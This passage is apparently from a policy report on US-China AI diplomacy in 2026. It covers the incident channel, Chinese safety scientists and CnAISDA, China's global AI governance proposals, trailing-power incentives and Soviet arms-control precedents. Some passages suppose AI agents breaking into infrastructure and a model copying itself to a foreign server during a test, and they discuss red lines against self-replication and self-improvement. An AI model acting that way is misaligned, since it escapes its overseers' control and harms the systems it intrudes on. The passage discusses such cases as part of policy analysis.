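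He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and is far senior to Yang Tao, so Beijing seems to have given AI more weight than it did in 2024. But He Lifeng and Bessent were already meeting about tariffs, so adding AI to the agenda took little extra effort. China's Commerce Ministry said the follow-up would also go through the trade talks, so the next trade dispute could halt the AI dialogue.

Trump and Xi endorsed the results during Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. In the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed on a dialogue about "AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced much the same thing as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The White House uses "super intelligence"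 for all AI, so the term doesn't show that the two governments discussed systems far beyond human ability.

### What the incident channel would need

Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what one government would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. For that to work, he said, each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

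Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

In a crisis, it may be hard to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* piece in which Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. An attacker would also have good reason to call an attack an accident. A warning would be most useful if it included technical details the other side could check, such as which model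 was involved and how it got in. But those may be the details a company or an intelligence agency least wants to share.

China's agreement to the channel is weak evidence that its leaders fear catastrophe. Most of the agents known to have attacked outside systems in 2026 were American, so China may expect to receive more warnings than it sends. A Chinese report of a dangerous failure in one of the country's own labs would be much stronger evidence, because it would embarrass the government and might reveal how advanced the lab was.

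Some people close to the Chinese side want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said it had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argued that the channel should not remain a verbal promise, and that the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen when a party fails to report. A social media post doesn't commit anyone, but if Chinese negotiators formally proposed penalties, they would be offering to accept a small but real limit.

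### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), has proposed that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary for AI risks. Yuyuan Tantian put a similar task first on its list for November. It wanted both sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control.

Suppose a Chinese model copies itself to a foreign server during a test. One official might call this loss of control and another a data breach. If the channel covers only loss of control, the second official would see no reason to use it. The Chinese terms *anquan* and *shikong* are ambiguous, which makes this problem worse.

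CICIR is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, whose minister, Chen Yixin, left loss of control off his list of AI risks. Advocates of cooperation can welcome the connection, because an idea from CICIR probably reaches security officials more easily than one from a university. Hawks will notice that an intelligence service would benefit from learning which failures most worry US officials. Both may be right. Governments can also easily discuss definitions for years without accepting any limit, as China has done with autonomous weapons. The proposal would mean more if the two governments used the agreed terms to set a reporting threshold.

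### Guardrails in Shenzhen

Before the November meetings, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. Both ideas go further than a hotline, which is useful only after something has gone wrong, but exchanging testing methods wouldn't oblige anyone to stop a release.

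Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but did not report what the guardrails would prohibit. Trump said that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary. Bessent separately described an understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions.

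At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Any joint guardrails would have to be compatible with these remarks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's position with Xi's. Xi was publicly more eager to cooperate than Trump. A hawk would expect that from the leader of the trailing power, especially since Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips just before the summit.

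United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue itself, but no outcome had been widely reported by early December. Chan had told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave Trump more room to approve talks, but that anything like an arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Anthropic also thinks an American lead makes talks easier, but its reason is that the lead would make Beijing more willing to bargain.

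### What the scientists have signed

The best-known meetings between scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the main Chinese convener. The first four meetings each produced a statement.

| Place and date | Signatories included | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Register the most advanced models, and spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
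| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Xue Lan, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | Set red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Bengio, Hinton | Prepare international emergency plans and fund research into verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Bengio, Hinton, Russell | Make developers show that systems are safe before deployment, and agree on red lines that countries can verify |

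The scientists ask for far more than the governments have discussed. The incident channel overlaps a little with the emergency plans the scientists called for in Venice, but the two governments have announced nothing like the Beijing red lines. One of those red lines directly concerns Z.AI's plan for self-improving AI.

Tsinghua and Brookings have run a separate series of talks on AI and national security since 2019. It is a Track 2 dialogue, meaning the participants don't represent their governments, although some used to. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Tsinghua centre involved. The series has concentrated on narrower problems than IDAIS, such as military AI and shared definitions. These topics are closer to what officials might negotiate, but the talks provide less evidence about whether anyone in China fears extinction.

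Yao has made some of the starkest statements. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was "absolutely no question about it". He thought the machines themselves or malicious people could cause this.

Xue Lan, who studies government rather than computer science, is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In the 2024 *Science* article, he, Yao and others warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". He also led the drafting of a paper in which several Chinese institutions called AI safety a global public good, a term that suggests governments should share the cost of providing it.

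Zeng Yi (also written Yi Zeng) has done the most to raise the risk of human extinction from AI with international bodies. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues say it functions like a national AI safety institute, but for the city of Beijing.

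### How CnAISDA came about and what it lacks

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu helped build CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues based their account of its origins on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

They say the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came largely from abroad. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which Chinese scientists and officials attended. At a Beijing conference the following June, the physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists said they would like an institute of their own. A month later, the Third Plenum issued a clause on AI safety, which some people took as encouragement from the leadership.

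Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. At the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA officially launched five months later, at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders made it a network of existing institutions, which meant they did not have to choose one of the competing groups.

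Singer and his colleagues found in June 2025 that CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test AI models itself, although several of its members did. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. Fu said it had government support but did not say which part of the government the support came from.

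CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese. The English text of the document it presented in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls only for early warnings (预警). A threshold would be more demanding, because developers and governments can see when they have crossed it. But the Chinese text does mention catastrophic and existential risks, so its drafters were not hiding those fears from Chinese readers.

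### Do the scientists reach the leadership?

Cooperation advocates often quote Yao and Zeng as if they spoke for a worried government. This is justified only if the scientists' concerns change what the leaders believe or do. Hawks suspect that Beijing lets the scientists speak because they make China look responsible to foreigners.

Xue's case is some of the best evidence that experts' ideas reach the leadership. He chaired the expert committee whose 2021 ethics document said that AI should always be under human control, and Sheehan traced that phrase from the document to Xi. But the leadership may have liked the phrase because it suited the party's own desire for control. Xi has also used it mainly when addressing foreigners, and it does not appear in the April 2025 Politburo readout, which was written for a Chinese audience.

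Singer and his colleagues thought the readout suggested that CnAISDA's founders might be influencing the leadership, since Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That resembles what the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice seven months earlier. But Chinese law on emergencies has long used almost the same sequence of terms for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, so officials could have supplied it without AI scientists' help. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who lectured at the session, is not one of the four people Singer and his colleagues single out as CnAISDA's builders. This doesn't rule out the founders' influence, because advisers can also reach leaders through private reports.

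The scientists have official favour. In 2024 Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise, and Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. But Xi's letter was about Yao's scientific work, and Yao also trains many of the people who build China's AI. Leaders could value him highly for his research and teaching while paying little attention to his warnings.

CnAISDA's design supports the hawks' reading. An organisation meant to change Chinese policy would need staff and the power to test models more than an English website. Singer and his colleagues think the founders' concern is genuine, but they still conclude that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions.

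Fu Ying's defence of open models suggests that influence can also run in the other direction. In an article about CnAISDA's launch, she answered Bengio's warnings about open-weight AI by arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Her view may well be sincere, and many Western researchers share it, but it also suits China, whose companies rely on open models.

The scientists speak to Chinese audiences as well as foreigners. Yao made his prediction of elimination in Shanghai, and the *People's Daily* published Zeng's suggestion to slow down. If the government had wanted only foreigners to hear these warnings, it would probably have kept them out of its main newspaper. The evidence seems to fit a middle position, in which the scientists supply the leadership with ideas and wording but have not yet changed its priorities. Their role could still matter in a crisis, such as a serious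 accident caused by a Chinese model, because officials would need advice quickly and these scientists already have plans and foreign contacts. Soviet leaders did listen to some of their scientists who attended similar meetings during the Cold War.

Adopting one of the scientists' demanding proposals at home would reveal more about Beijing's views than further speeches abroad, which would settle little because both sides expect them. Beijing could, for example, give CnAISDA or one of its members the staff and legal power to test unreleased models, or apply the Beijing red line on self-improvement to Z.AI. The hawks' explanation predicts neither, only that CnAISDA will stay busy at international conferences and become less active if foreign governments lose interest. China's choice of delegates for future rounds of the official dialogue would also be informative. If only trade officials and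 diplomats attend, Beijing is probably treating AI as one more item in the relationship. If scientists who have warned about loss of control help to set the reporting threshold, they will have at least some influence over what the state does.

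## China's proposals for global AI governance and the strategy of a trailing power

Since 2023 China's government has published its own proposals for governing AI worldwide. They are useful evidence of its aims because Beijing chose the subjects itself, which it could not do in talks with Washington. Advocates of cooperation quote the passages on human control, while hawks quote the complaints about technology restrictions and think China is asking for whatever would help it catch up.

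### The Global AI Governance Initiative, clause by clause

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before, and Britain's Bletchley summit was two weeks away. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a short preamble and 11 unnumbered suggestions, which the table lists in order.

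| Clause | What China asks for | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put people first, and use AI for sustainable development and against climate change | Development |
| 2 | Respect other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI, and do not use it to interfere in their affairs | Sovereignty |
| 3 | Keep AI from terrorists and organised criminals, and be prudent with military AI | Catastrophic risk, in part |
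| 4 | Give all countries equal rights to develop AI, share it on open-source terms, and end exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | Technology barriers |
| 5 | Test AI systems according to their risk, and have developers keep AI under human control | Catastrophic risk |
| 6 | Pass laws that protect personal data | Privacy |
| 7 | Avoid bias and discrimination | Fairness |
| 8 | Set up ethical guidelines, reviews and accountability | Ethics |
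| 9 | Decide by consensus, move gradually and respect differences in national policy | How countries should make rules |
| 10 | Develop technology for governing AI and preventing its risks | Safety in general |
| 11 | Give developing countries more say, and discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework | UN role |

Only the fifth clause clearly concerns loss of control. It is addressed to "R&D entities" (organisations that develop AI) and mentions human control in the same sentence as accurate data. The document asks governments to classify and test AI systems, but does not ask them to stop any project. The third clause covers misuse by terrorists, which could include an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, though it gives no examples.

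China was blunter about technology barriers. The phrase "we oppose" appears four times in the English text, aimed at political manipulation, exclusive groups, barriers to the AI supply chain and the theft of personal data. China did not name any kind of AI system that it opposed building.

The eleventh clause is the most promising for anyone who wants an international agreement, since a UN institution could in principle set limits or inspect laboratories. But China supported only "discussions" about creating one. The ninth clause would have countries proceed gradually and by consensus, so either China or the United States could block any rule it disliked. China's ambassador sent the Initiative to the UN within a week. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists it under agenda items ranging from sustainable development to the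 ban on biological weapons.

The July 2026 edition of MIRI's memo quotes the tenth and eleventh clauses of the Initiative. It leaves out the fourth, as a hawk would expect. More surprisingly, it also leaves out the line about human control, which would have been the best evidence in the Initiative for MIRI's case.

### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had used more vivid language three months before the Initiative, saying that AI should not become a "runaway horse". He was speaking on 18 July 2023 at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which Britain chaired. The United States warned at the meeting against using AI for censorship and repression, according to South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*.

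In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) said that AI's effects might exceed human understanding and that countries should keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He called for early warning and response systems, testing throughout an AI system's life, and assurance that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". A few sentences later, he accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing other countries' progress.

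MIRI's excerpt ends with Zhang's remark about a stop button. In his next sentence, Zhang said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". That is the closest any of these proposals comes to asking anyone not to build something. Most of the leading AI companies in July 2023 were American, so a hawk can argue that Zhang was asking China's competitors to hold back. But he did not exempt Chinese companies, and he did not say which technologies he meant or who would decide.

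### The 2025 Action Plan

China released its next major proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points, and safety is the tenth. Earlier points cover innovation, data centres, open-source software, energy and the use of AI in public services.

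In its point on safety, the plan calls for timely risk assessments, shared information about threats, emergency response and AI that is easier to interpret. Two points later, in a passage about helping developing countries, the plan suggests platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. This is one of its more practical ideas, because countries would first have to agree on what a good safety test is.

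The plan mentions "controllability" but neither human control nor loss of control, so it is weaker than the Initiative on that subject. It is also milder about technology barriers. Its second point calls on countries to "reduce and remove" them but does not mention monopolies or coercion. Both changes were probably made because China wanted a conference with many foreign guests to adopt the plan, and such texts tend to omit contentious points. The missing words are therefore poor evidence that Beijing had become less worried, particularly as TC260 expanded its treatment of loss of control that same year.

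The document also calls for a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue among governments to start work soon, though neither has the power to restrict what a country builds.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the same conference, China proposed an international organisation for AI. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries as founders. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU member signed in July.

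By November WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China's legislature was the first to approve the agreement and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia accepted the agreement the same month. It isn't clear whether WAICO legally exists yet, because Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's decree accepting it.

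Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that being first to ratify the agreement showed China's sincerity and firm commitment, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. But China gave up very little by ratifying, because it proposed the organisation and will host it.

WAICO seems intended mainly for development. Asked about its purpose in July, Lin Jian of China's Foreign Ministry spoke of aligning countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Xi had just promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered an AI-powered weather warning system to 30 countries. Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists making AI safe among WAICO's aims, but mentions no power to inspect laboratories or limit models. When a Chinese reporter asked how WAICO would relate to the UN's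 work on AI, Lin said that China supported governance under the UN framework, but he described no formal link. China had asked in 2023 for discussions about an institution within that framework, and has since founded an independent one in Shanghai.

WAICO fits poorly with the hawkish view that China wants international rules in order to slow the United States down, since an organisation that the United States has not joined cannot restrain American companies. It makes more sense as a way to win users and influence standards in developing countries, which Di, the Renmin University professor, expects to be decisive in the competition between American and Chinese AI. The day after the signing, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued a plan that also fits this reading. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing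 power and open-source development among the plan's areas of cooperation.

NIPP offers one explanation for both rules and markets. It takes up the strategist Colin Gray's idea that technology races are really about politics, and argues that Washington and Beijing are competing over how to organise the world, with AI as a means. This describes WAICO well, but it is less useful for judging whether China's leaders fear catastrophe, because a government could want to lead the developing world and also fear runaway AI.

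### Who gains from restraint

The hawks' argument about trailing powers could apply to any country. A trailing power gains from restraint on the leader, so it has a reason to call for restraint even if it thinks the danger is imaginary. The Soviet Union, for example, proposed banning atomic bombs in 1946, when only the United States had any.

Companies that trail a rival have the same incentive. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. He had just incorporated a competitor, xAI. The pause would have stopped OpenAI from moving ahead while letting everyone else catch up. But Yi Zeng and many academics signed the same letter without a company to promote, so a strategic motive for one signatory doesn't show that the others were insincere.

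"Restraint" also covers arrangements that affect the two sides very differently. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of a follower and both normally advance at the same speed. If we measure capability in months of normal progress, the follower starts at 0 and the leader at 12. Two years later, they would stand as follows.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
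| No restraint | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Both freeze | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Both advance at half speed | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither may go beyond 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| The leader alone slows to a quarter of its speed | 18 | 24 | −6 |

The results follow from a simple sum.

leader's new advantage = 12 − months of progress the leader gives up + months the follower gives up

A freeze delays each side by 24 months, so the gap stays the same. Under the cap at 18, the leader reaches it in six months and has to wait, and the follower draws level a year later. If the leader slows down alone, it loses 18 months of progress, which is more than its original 12-month lead, so it ends up six months behind. If it had lost less than 12 months, the gap would only have narrowed.

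A follower that did not fear AI would most like the leader to slow down alone. It would also welcome a cap, but it would have little reason to want a freeze, which would keep it in second place while it lasted. A follower that feared catastrophe might accept second place in return for safety. A Chinese proposal for a verified freeze on both sides would therefore be fairly good evidence of fear, whereas a demand that the Americans slow down would be almost no evidence either way. A proposal for a cap is harder to interpret because it would suit both a frightened follower and an opportunistic one.

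The example leaves out several things that matter in practice.

- The follower may depend on the leader. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, an American slowdown would slow them as well, and the gap might not reverse.
- The leader may be pulling away. If AI speeds up AI research, a leader that is 12 months ahead today might be 20 months ahead in two years. Even a follower with no fear would then prefer a freeze to no restraint. A follower that expects to overtake would refuse one.
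- Equal models do not mean equal power. Under a cap, a country with many more advanced chips could still run many more copies of its best permitted model.

An observer needs to know how a country expects the AI race to go without an agreement before treating its governance proposal as a sign of fear.

China has not asked for any of the arrangements in the table. Zhang's sentence about risky technologies comes closest, but the Initiative, the Action Plan and the official accounts of WAICO propose no freeze, cap or American slowdown. China most insistently asks other countries to stop holding it back. Their doing so would help it more reliably than a vague promise of American restraint. If chip controls slow the follower by three months a year, lifting them would close a 12-month gap in four years without slowing anyone down.

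This supports a broad version of the trailing-power argument, in which China favours whatever helps it catch up, but it counts against the narrower charge that China talks about AI safety mainly to slow the United States. A government with that aim would probably ask the United States to slow down, at least occasionally. A hawk could answer that Beijing knows Washington would ignore such a request and prefers to encourage general caution. That is possible, but on that reasoning almost any Chinese statement about safety would fit the charge.

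The Initiative's call to share AI "under open-source terms" is another test of the broad version. A trailing power usually has more to gain than to lose from sharing, but this should change as it catches up. Hsu wrote in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that the "generosity" of China's open models "was always temporary". The draft export controls of October 2026 only partly fit his prediction, because they largely exempt open models.

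### September 2026 as a test

After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower progress in September 2026, Guo complained of fearmongering, and the *Global Times* described Amodei's essay as a Cold War playbook "packed with containment provisions", AP reported. If trailing powers want the leader to slow down, Beijing should have welcomed these calls. In an essay that weekend, state security minister Chen Yixin called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint.

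This seems at first to refute the theory. An opportunistic follower would have lost nothing by praising the American executives for their sense of responsibility and urging them to start at once.

But Amodei wanted the slowdown combined with chip controls and other measures to hold China back. If American companies gave up six months of progress under such a plan and tighter controls set Chinese companies back nine, the lead would grow from 12 months to 15. A follower with no interest in safety would have good reason to oppose that plan, even though it includes an American slowdown.

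The September episode therefore calls for a more specific theory, which predicts that a trailing power will favour restraint that narrows the gap and oppose restraint that preserves or widens it. Beijing's reaction fits this version, but a government that feared both AI and American dominance could have reacted the same way, so the reaction is better evidence of China's priorities than of its beliefs.

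Beijing also seems to have used the hawks' own argument against them. Hawks think a trailing country that calls for restraint is probably trying to catch up, and the *Global Times* reasoned that a leading country that does so is trying to stay ahead. The Chinese AI expert Gong Ke made a milder version of this point at a Hong Kong forum in December. He said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

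The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei did want the American lead to be as large as possible. When Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer, but she found that their policies implied a larger lead is always better. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that American anxiety about China is driven less by measured capability gaps than by alarming, sometimes misleading stories about Chinese advantages. If she is right, the United States could keep postponing its own slowdown while tightening controls on China, which Beijing would find hard to distinguish from containment.

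Both suspicions are reasonable grounds for discounting what the other side says, but neither shows that the other side is lying. Every country is ahead, behind or close to level in the race, so if its position were enough to dismiss its proposals, no government could ever show that it was sincere. One way to show sincerity is to accept a competitive disadvantage. Altman said that OpenAI's slower development had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, the Free Press Journal reported. If that is true, Beijing was wrong to treat the American warnings as mere tactics. Nobody in China's government has announced a comparable sacrifice of progress at the frontier.

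Chinese laboratories may have had a simpler reason for not wanting to slow down. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Mint concluded that the people building and regulating China's best models do not believe they have yet made anything like a nuclear weapon. People who hold that view need no strategic motive to reject a pause on their own models. They might still support a limit on stronger models, which in practice would be a cap above China's present level.

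Wen Gao's idea of restricting only AI systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals would be a cap of this kind. Amodei, in his later essay, asked for a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself. If both countries adopted the speed limit, it would roughly preserve the American lead, while Gao's restriction would probably bind American companies first. Each man may sincerely think his proposal is safer, but each proposal also suits his own country. (As an American law alone, Amodei's limit would cost the United States some of its lead.)

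Xue Lan, who chaired the Hong Kong discussion, warned that developers might be unable to tell in advance that a frontier model was about to break through its limits, according to The Free Press Journal. This practical objection applies especially to Gao's idea, because a cap works only if developers can recognise a forbidden system before they finish building it.

Chip controls make any of these bargains harder to imagine. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank, told AP that each country wants to prevent the other from having a technological chokehold over it. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power. One possible answer is a limit that applies equally to both countries, perhaps with some of the controls eased in return for inspections. Nobody made Beijing such an offer in September,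 so its rejection of the American calls is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

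## The Soviet record in arms control as an analogy

Hawks and advocates of cooperation both look to the Soviet Union to judge how China might respond to an offer of equal limits. Like China, it was a one-party state that trailed the United States in important technologies and kept its own work secret. Hawks point out that it cheated on treaties, while advocates of cooperation point out that it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under American inspection. Both are right, but they are mostly describing different episodes.

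### A ban before inspection

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about half a dozen. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new United Nations commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs in the final stage.

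Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, later called this "the very opposite of international inspection" (Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*). Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and its first reactor started up days before the commission voted on Baruch's plan in December. The Soviet Union abstained, and its veto in the Security Council left the plan with no chance of adoption.

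Hawks use this episode to show that a dictatorship can propose a ban it does not intend to keep. In *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei draws lessons for superintelligence and writes that agreements are hard, "especially with dictatorships".

Soviet archives mostly support the hawks. The historian David Holloway describes them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved adding inspection to the Soviet proposals. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

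But the American offer was also poor. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources first, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), a study written with AI in mind, concludes that by mid-1946 the American government was also negotiating only for propaganda. An official Soviet history in the Marxists Internet Archive says that the plan would have put Soviet nuclear production under American control and helped American spies. The complaint is self-serving, but secrecy about where Soviet factories were was a defence against atomic attack.

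In June 1947 Gromyko went further and proposed an international commission with its own inspectors, access to nuclear facilities and the right to investigate suspected violations. Goldschmidt thought at the time that this was a real concession, and later compared it to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Western countries rejected it, so nobody found out whether Stalin would have let the inspectors in. Given his crash programme, he probably would not have shown them much.

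### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention gives hawks a stronger case. Britain's draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union signed in April 1972, a few months after its Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme.

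The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The director of one major laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, and British and American officials then pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times to close the programme, without success. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe how Ken Alibek of Biopreparat delivered a written denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true".

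Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Talks on opening Russia's military laboratories continued until 1996 but failed, and three of them were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg gave his account to Congress in 2014.

An American double agent had falsely told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, but Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that this had not affected the decision to cheat. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can sign a ban on a terrible weapon while planning to build more of it. It is weaker evidence about promises that inspectors can check, because this treaty had no inspectors.

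### The radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar inland could help guide defensive missiles. Soviet planners wanted to cover a gap in the north-east, but the permitted site had brutal weather and no infrastructure. They built far inland instead, near Krasnoyarsk. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet officials, explains that the planners chose the site to save money and had a cover story ready about tracking objects in space.

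American satellites found the radar in 1983. Hardliners in Washington were right that it was a violation but probably wrong to think it showed that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), CIA analysts concluded in a secret 1986 report that it was an early-warning radar and that its builders had wanted to save money.

That December, an official on the Central Committee's staff conceded in an internal note that the radar broke the treaty. Soviet diplomats kept denying it, proposed turning the site into an international space centre, and sought concessions in return for action. In August 1988 the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar came down (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the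 radar was "an open violation of ABM" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about the radar two years earlier.

Hawks see Krasnoyarsk as deliberate cheating followed by six years of lies. After the Soviets confessed, Fisher demanded a second confession, about Soviet missile defences, in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (1989), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Cooperation advocates can answer that satellites detected the violation and that Gorbachev gave up an expensive radar because he wanted the next treaty.

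### Inspectors at the factory gate

Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory. The Americans chose the Votkinsk plant, which still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

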